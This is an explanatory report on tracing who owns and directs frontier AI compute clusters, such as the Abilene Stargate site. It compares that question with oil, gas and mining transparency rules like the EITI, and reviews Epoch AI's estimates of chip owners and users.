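# Tracing who ultimately owns and directs frontier compute clusters: what the disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining can teach

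## What it means to own or direct a training cluster

A frontier training cluster is a very large group of connected AI chips, at one site or a few linked sites, that can train the most advanced models. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, takes more computing than any other part of developing one. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure. It draws 1,246 megawatts. CoStar, a property-data company, estimates that 1,000 megawatts can supply 750,000 to 1 million homes.

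Clusters of this size cost tens of billions of dollars, and companies often split the cost and the work. One company may own the land, another the building and a third the chips, while a fourth trains its models there. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use. A cluster can therefore have several owners, and identifying them does not establish who directs it. Ownership is similarly hard to trace in oil and mining, where the company that holds a licence may be a front for someone else. Since 2003, governments, companies and campaigners in that sector have responded by creating registers of the people behind companies, publishing contracts and reporting payments to governments. Whether these measures would suit computing depends partly on what it means to own a cluster.

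### One cluster in layers

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is unusually well documented publicly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry updated in November 2026, puts the site's capacity at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. Oracle, a software and cloud company, owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but neither company owns the land.

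Lancium, a campus developer, owns the land at the Abilene campus. It also owns the electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a directory of data centres. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), a bid for a Texas economic-development award, reports that Lancium leased part of the campus to Crusoe, a data-centre developer, which began constructing eight buildings there for Oracle. Electricity comes from on-site gas turbines and the Texas grid. The turbines supply 300 of the roughly 1,200 megawatts the campus needs, so the cluster cannot run at full load without the grid.

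Crusoe shares ownership of the buildings with investors. In May 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced the second phase of a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment platform, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a large asset manager. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan had lent most of the money, $9.6 billion in two loans, while Crusoe and Blue Owl had put in about $5 billion in cash. According to the same report, Oracle had agreed to lease the site for 15 years and would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips, then lease their computing power to OpenAI. The Stargate company, whose name the site carries, had not invested in it.

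The sums are hard to reconcile. Oracle's reported $40 billion for chips alone exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for the entire cluster, and the development corporation counted more than $47 billion of investment. The division of roles is better supported, because the owners, the city's development agency and outside researchers all describe it similarly.

The user has been the easiest layer to change. According to Siegler, Elon Musk's AI company xAI was in line for the Abilene site before it withdrew and OpenAI took its place. OpenAI and Oracle then planned to expand into neighbouring buildings but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took those buildings instead, as Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* records. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, the company training models next door, with a stake of roughly 27%, according to Fortune (2026). Crusoe remained the developer throughout, so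 a record of only the landowner and the developer would have shown neither the changes of user nor Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

### Who can decide what

The announcements of the Abilene deals leave out the clauses that define each party's exact powers, but the general pattern follows from ordinary property and contract law. OpenAI chooses what runs on the cluster, including which model to train and when, and who may use the result. Oracle chooses which customer gets the computing capacity, but gives up most of that choice for the length of the contract.

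As owner, Oracle can also sell the chips or ship them elsewhere, but if it has pledged them to a lender, the lender will normally have to agree. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that even a cluster wholly owned by one technology company may serve as collateral for debt. Crusoe and its partners cannot move the chips in their halls, though they can usually end the lease if Oracle stops paying. A lender has little say while the payments arrive, but after a default it can often take over the building or the company that owns it. Whoever controls the electricity supply can also stop the machines without owning them.

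SpaceX's Colossus sites are a more informative example of the terms for cutting off a tenant. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, rents capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side may end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total value. The notice period means that Anthropic is assured of only about three months of computing at a time, and its landlord trains a competing model, Grok, at one of the same sites.

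Musk went further in a social-media post, saying that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity (reproduced in Willison 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Willison presumed that Musk would judge whether it had. A post is weaker evidence of a legal right than a securities filing. Whether SpaceX has this right also matters less than it seems, because the notice clause lets it end the agreement without giving such a reason.

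Governments also hold powers over training clusters. A state may claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals and companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applied the second principle to 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. The United States could therefore claim legal authority over a good deal of computing in other countries. Both figures are rough, because they rest on news reports and announcements up to the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

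*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, cites a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues with three levels of sovereignty over computing: the territory, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. At Abilene all three are American. If a cluster in another country had an American cloud provider, the two governments could give its operator conflicting orders. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Whether a government can get at the data or halt the computing depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing treaties.

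### Four words for the people involved

The *legal owner* is the person or company recorded as holding an asset or its shares. The *beneficial owner* is the human being who ultimately owns, benefits from or controls a company, even if the records name someone else. A nominee holds shares or office in their own name on behalf of someone else, so they are a legal owner but not a beneficial owner. The *operator* runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it. The *tenant* rents the building or computing capacity and decides what runs there.

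The terms "operator" and "tenant" are hard to apply at Abilene. Oracle provides the cloud service, but Epoch AI treats it as the chip owner and not as the operator of the facility, so the site has two operators in different senses. It also has two tenants, since Oracle rents the buildings and OpenAI rents the computing. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm on the deal, names neither and mentions only a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant", a hyperscaler being one of the giant cloud companies. The development corporation's application shows that this tenant was Oracle, but OpenAI is the tenant that matters for the question of who directs the cluster.

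A search for beneficial owners traces a company's shareholders, then their shareholders, until it reaches people. OpenAI's right to use the chips comes from a contract with Oracle, so the search would miss it even if every disclosure were accurate. A perfect register of the people who ultimately own the Abilene buildings would lead to the investors in Crusoe and Blue Owl's funds, who have no evident say in what OpenAI trains.

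Tracing a cluster's owner often starts at a *special-purpose vehicle*, a company set up to hold one asset or project, often with outside investors and its own debt. These vehicles have ordinary commercial uses. Partners can divide the shares however they like, and lenders can rely on one building and its rent for repayment without taking on the risks of the sponsors' other businesses. If the project fails, the losses are usually limited to the vehicle. Meta's Hyperion data centre will be jointly owned with outside parties.

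An outsider who looks up the owner of a building held through a vehicle may find only an unfamiliar company name. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), a state building record for the first hall at Abilene, gives the owner as "Abilene DC 1, LLC", with an address in Denver, and the project as "Project Ludicrous". The tenant field gives an individual's name, and neither Oracle nor OpenAI appears in the record. Ownership can also change without any change to the property record, because the partners can sell shares in the company while the company still owns the building.

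### Working out who counts as an owner

Most disclosure laws require a company to declare only people whose stake passes a reporting threshold, often 25%. A stake held through other companies has to be calculated, and there is more than one way to do it.

Suppose a person holds 60% of company A, and company A holds 40% of the company that owns a cluster. Multiplying the two stakes gives the person 24% of the cluster company, so a 25% threshold keeps them off the register. But someone with 60% of the votes in A can normally decide how A uses all of its votes in the cluster company. If the law attributes A's whole stake to the person who controls A, that person's stake counts as 40%, and they have to be on the register.

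Both numbers are right, because they measure different things. If the cluster company pays out $100 and A passes on everything it receives, $40 reaches A and $24 reaches the person, so 24% is the person's share of the money. The 40% is a share of the votes, and it is the number that matters when trying to find out who could have the chips sold or a tenant removed.

The gap widens as the chain gets longer:

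| Chain of holdings | Share by multiplying | Share by attributing to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Person holds 60% of A; A holds 40% of the cluster company | 24% | 40% |
| Person holds the other 40% of A; A holds 40% of the cluster company | 16% | None, since this person does not control A |
| Person holds 51% of A; A holds 51% of B; B holds 51% of the cluster company | 13.3% | 51% |

The person in the last row has a majority at every level and can control the cluster company's decisions, but their multiplied stake is barely half of the 25% threshold. A 10% threshold would catch all three people by multiplication alone. In the first example, a small change in the holdings would also be enough, since the product would be 25.2% if A held 42% instead of 40%. Anyone who knows the formula can arrange their holdings to stay below the threshold.

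The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation uses both methods. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) sets the threshold at 25% or more. Companies multiply the percentages along each ownership chain, then add the results if one person has several chains. The law firm KG Legal gives the example of someone who owns 80% of a company that holds 25% of another, and so has 20% of the second company by that route before counting any other shares. If this were the only test, the 24% owner would not count as a beneficial owner.

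The European Union's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) adds a second test, which covers people whom multiplication misses. It applies to chains that combine control at one layer with an ownership stake without control at another. Anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in a second company is a beneficial owner of the second, so the person with 60% of A qualifies. In the reverse case, someone with 30% of a company that holds 70% of the cluster company has only 21% by multiplication, but also qualifies because the company in the middle has control. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) defines control as being able to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions, and a person can have it by means other than shares.

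Britain achieves a similar result through separate declarations. Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* explains that a company there may declare a British parent company instead of the person behind it, on the assumption that the parent has filed its own declaration. A reader would find A listed with its 40%, turn to A's entry, and find the person with 60%. This requires no multiplication, but it works only if the parent is registered in Britain, and the register gives stakes in bands such as 25–50% instead of exact figures.

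Ownership formulas can't identify an owner when every investor's share is small, as may be the case in funds like those behind the Abilene buildings. For a fund, the European Union looks for anyone who holds 25% of the units or can influence its investment policy. If a company can find no beneficial owner, it must say so, explain why, and supply the details of its senior managers. The register then lists executives rather than owners, though their names may be the most useful information available.

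### Why governments and the public want to know

Computing has attracted regulators because it is easier to monitor and control than other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large clusters are detectable and measurable, that owners can deny users access to them, and that few companies make the chips. But a government that can see a cluster by satellite still needs to know whom to contact about it.

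Who owns or directs a cluster matters most directly for export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a seller needs to know who ultimately owns a buyer in a third country. Knowing the owner isn't enough, because a company barred from buying the chips can try to rent them abroad. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese-owned chips exclude computing that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds.

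Safety rules need a responsible party. If a law required a report on every large training run, the developer would be best placed to describe the model, and the cloud provider could report how much computing the customer had used. Sastry and colleagues discuss reporting by both. Neither duty would naturally fall on the joint venture that owns the building, even though the building record names it as the owner.

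Concentration of power is harder to see when clusters are examined one at a time, because a person or fund could hold large stakes in several of them through separate vehicles. Nobody would notice the total without tracing every vehicle. Disclosure also carries a political risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing AI through computing could itself centralise power, in this case with whoever does the governing.

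The city of Abilene and Taylor County granted their first tax abatements in over a decade to attract the campus. They later amended the agreements so that development partners such as Crusoe could share in the abatements. The development corporation expects the finished site to pay the city about $22.6 million a year in property tax for 20 years, equal to 32% of the city's property-tax budget for 2025. Its application has no figure for the tax that the city and county gave up, or for how the benefit is divided among Lancium, Crusoe and their investors.

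## The three disclosure rules built for oil, gas and mining

Abilene's residents have a published estimate of the tax the campus will pay, but in the 1990s people in many oil- and mineral-producing countries had no such figure. Foreign companies paid the governments of these countries royalties, taxes and signing fees, often under confidential contracts, and outsiders could not check how much money had arrived or who had received it.

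Many of these countries stayed poor, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. In *Beyond extractive sector transparency*, Clare Short defines it as people's lives improving less in countries with such resources than in comparable countries without them. One explanation is that a government that relies on payments from a few companies has less need for its taxpayers' consent. Another, the one disclosure mainly addresses, is that officials can divert money more easily when nobody knows how much there should be.

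### A demand for law and a voluntary answer

In 1999 Global Witness, a British campaign group, began exposing corruption in Angola, where oil money was flowing during a civil war. It then helped to found Publish What You Pay, a coalition that had more than 120 member organisations by June 2003. Global Witness (2003) set out the coalition's demand that stock-market regulators require oil and mining companies to report their net payments to every government as a condition of being listed. The coalition wanted a legal duty because a company that published on its own risked breaching its confidentiality agreements with the host government.

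Britain offered a milder scheme. Prime Minister Tony Blair launched the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in September 2002, according to the EITI's *Statement of Principles and Agreed Actions* (2003), which invited governments and companies to work together voluntarily. Global Witness objected that the scheme only encouraged producer governments to open their books. *EITI and pathways to improve natural resource governance*, a study from U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, gives two reasons why the voluntary version was adopted. Western governments and stock-exchange regulators resisted a listing rule, and such a rule would have missed the many unlisted national oil companies. The study also describes another motive, which was to tame the campaigners by enrolling them in a slow, constructive process.

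About 140 representatives of governments, companies, investors and campaign groups agreed on 12 principles in London in June 2003. Publish What You Pay (2003) listed seven countries that had committed to a pilot, among them Azerbaijan, Nigeria and Indonesia. According to the EITI's own *Anniversary Report 2023* (2023), the first detailed criteria, in 2005, covered payments and revenues but had no rules on how often or how promptly countries must report. Rules on timing followed in 2009. The first EITI Standard, the rulebook that members agree to follow, dates from 2013, and revisions in 2016, 2019 and 2023 added duties on ownership and contracts.

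At the end of 2025 the EITI had 55 member countries. The Solomon Islands has since rejoined, according to Solomon Times' *Solomon Islands rejoins global extractives transparency initiative* (2026). The United States is a former member. Angola, where the campaign began, joined only in 2022 and scored 63.5 out of 100 in its first assessment, in 2025. The EITI's *2025 Progress Report* says EITI disclosures revealed the scale of Angola's oil-backed borrowing from Chinese investors, but that confidentiality laws still restrict the publication of tax and payment data.

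### How a voluntary scheme sets rules

Countries join the EITI voluntarily. Once a government has joined, it must publish, and so must the oil, gas and mining companies working in the country, including private and state-owned ones. A *multi-stakeholder group* of officials, company representatives and civil society runs the scheme in each country. An international board judges the country's performance through a periodic assessment called Validation and can suspend or expel a country that falls short.

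The national groups choose the definition of a beneficial owner, within limits, and decide which payments are large enough to matter and which exploration contracts to publish. The EITI wants them to decide by consensus, so companies and officials help decide how much they themselves disclose. This discretion probably makes governments more willing to join, but it also means that two members in good standing may publish quite different things.

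The wording of each provision determines how binding it is. A country must do whatever the Standard "requires". If something is "expected", the national group must discuss it and record its reasons for disclosing or not. Anything "encouraged" is optional and does not affect the overall assessment. Some of the best-known provisions on ownership are optional.

### Ownership: who stands behind the licence

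The ownership rule covers every company that holds, or applies for, a stake in a licence or contract to explore for or produce oil, gas or minerals. Because it includes applicants, officials can check who is behind a bid before awarding a licence or contract. The EITI's 2013 Standard only recommended public registers. The EITI adopted a disclosure requirement in 2016 and made it mandatory from January 2020. By 2023, more than 30 countries were publishing some ownership data.

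The Standard covers both direct and indirect beneficial owners. The government must ask companies who these owners are, and companies must disclose the answer publicly. The declaration gives the owner's name, nationality and country of residence, the size of the stake, and how the person exercises ownership or control. Countries must also publish the legal owners and their shares. They do not have to publish the full chain of companies in between, although the Standard encourages companies to do so. A single public register is also optional, and some countries list the names in an annual report instead.

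Each national group sets its own reporting threshold. Since 2023 the Standard has encouraged a threshold of 10% or lower, and EITI (2023) explains that a lower figure gives the public a fuller view of who benefits. But a country can keep a 25% threshold without losing marks.

The rules are stricter for politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public posts such as ministers, senior judges and heads of state-owned companies. Governments must request disclosure of their holdings, whatever the size. Open Ownership's *2023 EITI Standard* (2023) explains that this is meant to expose conflicts of interest in awarding and managing licences. A minister who decides on a licence has a conflict of interest even with a 2% stake. Earlier practice was looser. In Britain, UK EITI (2016) asked for these owners only if they held more than 5%.

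Suppose that three companies hold an oil licence together. The first is listed on a stock exchange, the second belongs to the state and the third is private. An entrepreneur owns 70% of the private company, a business partner has 26% and the deputy oil minister has 4%. Each of the three companies makes its own disclosure:

| Company in the joint venture | What it must disclose |
|---|---|
| Listed company | The name of the stock exchange and a link to its filings there |
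| State-owned company | The state that owns or controls it, the size of the stake and how the state exercises control |
| Private company, with a 10% threshold | The entrepreneur and the partner, because of their stakes, and the deputy minister, because of the post |

If the person with 4% were an ordinary investor, the private company could leave the name out. The listed company does not have to name any individual owner, because the Standard relies on stock-exchange filings to identify its owners. The same applies to its wholly owned subsidiaries. This is reasonable where an exchange requires large shareholders to declare themselves, but less so where its rules are weak, so the Standard encourages national groups to review the filings.

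The rule is weakest on accuracy. National groups must agree on a way to ensure that declarations are reliable, but a senior manager's signature can be enough, and an owner hiding behind a nominee may be quite willing to supply one.

### Contracts: the full text, with conditions

Under the contract rule, countries disclose what the government has promised the people behind a company, which an ownership register does not show. The 2019 revision requires member countries to publish every contract and licence that they grant, sign or amend from 1 January 2021. They are encouraged, but not required, to publish older agreements that have not been amended since then. This is a large exception in an industry where a contract may run for decades.

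The duty covers the full text of the contract, including later amendments and any annexes, addenda or riders that set out details of the extraction rights. Without this provision, a government could publish a standard contract and put the royalty rate or a tax holiday in an unpublished side document. The EITI has clarified that if a law or the contract itself defines what counts as an annex, the country should publish those documents. Otherwise the national group decides what counts. The group also decides which exploration contracts are important enough to disclose.

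Each country must list all its active contracts and mark which are public. For any it withholds, it must explain the legal or practical obstacle. Outsiders can use the list to see which contracts are missing, which they could not do with a website containing only the published ones.

The rule covers agreements "granted by, or entered into by, the government". It therefore excludes bank loans to the oil company, private agreements between partners about who runs the field, and most contracts with suppliers. The Standard separately encourages governments to publish agreements to sell the state's share of production and loans that they will repay in oil.

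EITI (2022) argues that publishing contracts helps governments as well as citizens, since a tax office may never have seen the contract that a mining ministry signed. One contract can impose duties that several agencies have to monitor, and they need the text to do so.

Practice has lagged behind the rule. Publish What You Pay's *Unfinished Business* found that 37 member countries, or 65%, disclosed their contracts only partially or not at all in 2023. The share that had deliberately published at least one contract had stopped rising at 70%. Some countries have made progress since then. In December 2025, Guinea published revised agreements for Simandou, one of the world's largest mining projects, including their tax terms and the provisions on who may use the infrastructure.

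### Payments: two sets of books

Payment disclosure was the EITI's original purpose. Companies publish what they paid the government, and government bodies publish what they received. The figures cover taxes, royalties, fees and other payments. Some states take their share in oil or minerals, so the Standard also has rules for payments in kind. The national group sets a *materiality* threshold, below which a payment or a company is too small to significantly affect the overall figures.

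Countries must break the figures down by company, receiving body, type of revenue and project. A project usually means the activity under a single contract or licence, though closely connected agreements with similar terms may count as one. Readers can use project figures to compare a payment with the contract that produced it, which they can't do with a national total. The figures don't have to be recent, and data for 2023 could appear as late as 31 December 2025.

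In a reconciliation, an independent accountant typically collects both sets of figures and compares them line by line. Suppose that a mining company reports paying $100 million and the government reports receiving $92 million from it. The $8 million gap could be theft, but there are duller explanations to rule out first. One possible breakdown, with invented amounts in millions of dollars, is as follows:

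| Item | Company reports | Government reports | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tax sent on 30 December that reached the treasury in January | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Royalty paid to a province, which the national figures omit | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gold delivered in kind, which the two sides value differently | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Income tax, from which only the government subtracts a refund | 20.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
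| Licence fee with no matching receipt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All other payments, on which the two sides agree | 63.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Total | 100.0 | 92.0 | 8.0 |

Each explanation needs its own evidence. Bank records will show whether the tax arrived in January, and the province can confirm its royalty. For the gold, the accountant needs the weight, the price each side used and the valuation date. Refund records will settle the fourth item. If all four explanations are confirmed, they account for $7.5 million of the gap and leave $0.5 million unexplained. The licence fee may have been recorded in the wrong ledger, the company may have paid it under a subsidiary's name, or the money may have gone to an official's private account. The next step would be to ask the company for the receipt and the number of the account it paid into.

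Relying on totals alone would be risky because errors can cancel out. If the government had also double-counted an unrelated $0.5 million tax payment, that error would offset the missing licence fee in the total.

The three rules are more useful together than apart, because even a perfect match in the reconciliation shows only that the company and the treasury recorded the same amount, not that the company paid enough. If the contract sets a royalty of 5% and the mine produced gold worth $600 million, the company owes $30 million. If it paid $20 million and the treasury recorded $20 million, the reconciliation would show no discrepancy. A reader with the contract and the production figures could spot the shortfall, and the ownership register might show whether anyone in government stood to gain from overlooking it.

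A national group can also agree that only one side will publish. This saves money and may be sensible where the official accounts are sound and independent auditors check them. But readers then can't compare the two sides' figures, so they have to trust the audit.

### Laws that follow the company home

Publish What You Pay eventually got much of the legal duty it wanted. Section 1504 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to make oil, gas and mining companies report payments to governments. The European Union added similar duties to its Accounting and Transparency Directives in 2013. Britain's regulations and Canada's Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act (ESTMA) followed in 2014. U4 suggests that the EITI may have helped these laws along by setting a precedent and getting the parties to talk.

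| Scheme | Who reports | Level of detail | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITI Standard, 2023 | Companies and government bodies in member countries | Company, government body, revenue type and project | The national group decides |
| US rule of 2020, under Section 1504 | Extractive companies that file annual reports with the SEC | Payment type and project, with a broader definition of "project" | $100,000 |
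| EU directives | Large or public-interest companies registered in the EU, and companies listed on its regulated markets | Government, payment type and project | €100,000 |
| Canada's ESTMA | Companies listed in Canada, and larger ones with a business or assets there | Recipient, payment type and project | C$100,000 |
| UK regulations of 2014 | Large and public-interest companies, with a parallel rule for listed ones | Government, payment type and project | £86,000 |

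The reporting thresholds are low for an industry in which a company can pay hundreds of millions on a single project. *The Reports on Payments to Governments Regulations 2014* (2014), the British text, applies its £86,000 threshold to a single payment or to the total of related payments in one financial year, so four related payments of £25,000 count. It also forbids companies from splitting payments artificially to stay below the threshold.

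British law counts regional and local authorities and some state-owned companies as governments, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. A British company would therefore have to report the $2 million provincial royalty in the example even if the national treasury left it out. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates listed companies, requires them to value payments in kind and explain the method, which would help put a value on the gold. Listed companies must file within six months of the end of the financial year, far sooner than the EITI requires.

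Britain had to amend its regulations in 2015 to correct drafting errors. According to IAS Plus' *Reports on Payments to Government Regulations 2014 come into force* (2014), the most significant correction changed a definition so that a British parent company's report would include its overseas subsidiaries. International mining groups often operate through local subsidiaries, so the error could have left many of the payments the law was meant to reveal unreported.

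The biggest difference in detail among the three rules is how the American one defines a project. The SEC adopted its current rule in December 2020, after two earlier versions had failed. GableGotwals' *SEC Adopts Final Rules for the Disclosure of Payments* (2020), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule defines a project by country and major subnational jurisdiction, such as a state or province, where the 2016 version used the contract. A company might have two gold mines in one province, under separate contracts, and pay $60 million for the first and $5 million for the second. The EITI would normally require two figures. The American rule would accept a single figure of $65 million, and a reader could not use it to check whether the second mine was underpaying. A company may still choose to report by contract under the American rule.

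Some payments, such as income tax on a company's profits across a whole country, do not belong to any one project. British law lets the company report such a tax without dividing it among its mines, and the EITI has a similar rule. Project reports can therefore omit a large part of what a company pays.

The EITI applies only in member countries, where it covers even local private firms and state companies that have no foreign listing. The home-country laws cover a company's payments in countries that would never join the EITI, but they do not cover rivals registered and listed elsewhere. They also require only the company to report, so unless the government receiving the money publishes its receipts, there is nothing to compare the $100 million with.

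### From publication to sanction

The three rules rely on the same theory of how disclosure changes behaviour. Someone publishes the information, a reader understands it, the reader finds something wrong, and an authority with the necessary power imposes a sanction or corrects the problem. U4 describes a longer version, in which citizens also debate the information and demand reform, and considers it as fragile as its weakest link. If each of the four steps in the shorter version had a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, all four would work about 24% of the time.

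A government may gain an unearned reputation for openness by publishing harmless figures and withholding sensitive ones. The format of disclosure also matters, because separate reports may arrive two years late. About 37% of the data that the Standard requires now comes directly from government and company systems, up from about a quarter in 2023, and the rest still depends on such reports.

Few citizens will work through a production-sharing contract, so the readers are likely to be journalists, campaign groups, auditors and officials in other parts of the government. They need training and time, and in some countries courage. *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*, by the natural resources research group NRGI, reports that many civil society groups face exclusion, intimidation or reprisals. The EITI Standard does require governments to let participants speak freely. The EITI's membership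 list, *Countries*, shows that it has suspended Cameroon, the Central African Republic and Mexico for inadequate engagement with these groups or with companies.

Cameroon is an example of how far the EITI process can get. The country declared gold exports of 22 kilograms for 2023, while the United Arab Emirates recorded imports of more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon, nearly 700 times as much. The EITI report that compared the two figures set off a public debate, and the mining ministry introduced new rules for small-scale gold mining. But *L'ITIE lance son sommet à Bruxelles sur la transparence des ressources naturelles* (Cambier, 2026), a news report that presents the gap as a leading example of the EITI's work, mentions no one who has been punished for it. The comparison depended on foreign customs records, since the problem was not visible in Cameroon's own export figures.

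EITI reporting in Liberia identified suspicious transactions involving the petroleum regulator, the tax authority and the steel company ArcelorMittal. The national EITI group referred the transactions to the Liberia Anti-Corruption Commission, and the authorities planned a full audit of mining payments from 2018 to 2025. The EITI can expel a country, but it cannot fine a company or prosecute an official, so punishment depends on institutions that may be weak or may answer to the people under suspicion.

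Information can also be useful without exposing anyone, by helping a finance ministry or legislature secure better contract terms. A 2019 study used Nigeria's oil-revenue data to estimate that the country's failure to review the terms of oil contracts signed in 1993 had cost it $16 billion to $28 billion. Later that year, Nigeria changed the law to raise royalties and introduce periodic reviews. The EITI credits the study with contributing to the change. The government already had reason to raise royalties because it was short of money, but the estimate may have made it easier to win support for doing so.

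Disclosure can also deter bribery before it happens. An official who expects somebody to read the payment report may never ask for the bribe, so the rule can work without leading to any finding or sanction. U4 warns that such effects are hard to measure and that a lack of evidence for them does not mean they are absent. But we would also expect no findings or sanctions in a country where nobody reads the reports. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare them with countries or companies that were not subject to the rule.

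## How much public sources already show about who owns AI compute

A mining company listed in London has to publish what it pays each government, but a company that buys 100,000 AI chips has no similar duty to publish the purchase. Researchers therefore infer who owns AI computing from sales figures, satellite images, building permits and news reports. Their estimates are good enough to rank the largest corporate owners but weaker on who uses the chips. The researchers also don't try to identify the people who own or control the companies.

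### From chip sales to owners

The fullest public estimate is AI Chip Owners, a dataset that Epoch AI launched in April 2026. It starts with the sellers, because only a few companies design leading AI chips and most of them report their revenue. Epoch AI divides revenue by the average price to get a rough number of chips, then assigns those chips to buyers. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design themselves, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because the company sells most of the world's AI chips and has many customers.

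Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. The researchers divide that half among the customers using estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia, a market-research firm. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft provides 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres supplied about 88% of that total in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21%.

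The largest buyers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because they pay an estimated 5–10% less per chip. For example, if half of all chips sold go to buyers with a 10% discount, the average price is 95% of the full price. Those buyers pay 90%, so each dollar they spend buys about 6% more chips than the average dollar.

The researchers also compare the results with each company's capital spending. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of Nvidia's sales, about 11%, chips would have made up a shrinking part of its investment in 2025, during an AI building boom. They thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%, which is a sensible adjustment but a matter of judgement.

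The resulting estimates for the end of 2025, out of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, are as follows:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Approximate share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases only | Just over 1 million | 5% |
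| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |

The top five together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The ranking at the top is probably sound, because Google's lead is much larger than the likely errors. But roughly a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips belongs to companies that the dataset doesn't name. Many are probably among the dozens of small cloud companies. An owner who wanted to stay hidden would more likely be in this group than among the largest owners.

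In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. According to its list of corrections, the mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An EITI accountant would look for such errors by comparing the buyers' figures with the sellers', but most chip buyers publish no figures.

Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely in the dataset. It aims to show which companies control computing power and applies no strict legal or financial test. For example, it attributes all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. This makes sense for studying competition between AI companies, but a regulator that needed to know whom to serve with a legal order would need another source.

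The dataset also doesn't cover where the chips are. A separate Epoch AI project uses customs records to trace them. Its main result, reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

### Owners are not users

AI Chip Owners credits rented computing to the cloud company that rents it out. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have no entry of their own in the table, although they are among the largest users in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents separate estimates of how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

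| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. OpenAI chose to publish the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The researchers used this to estimate the number of chips, and got almost the same result from reports of what OpenAI spent on cloud services.

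Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, but other evidence points to an even lower number. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The difference may instead be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

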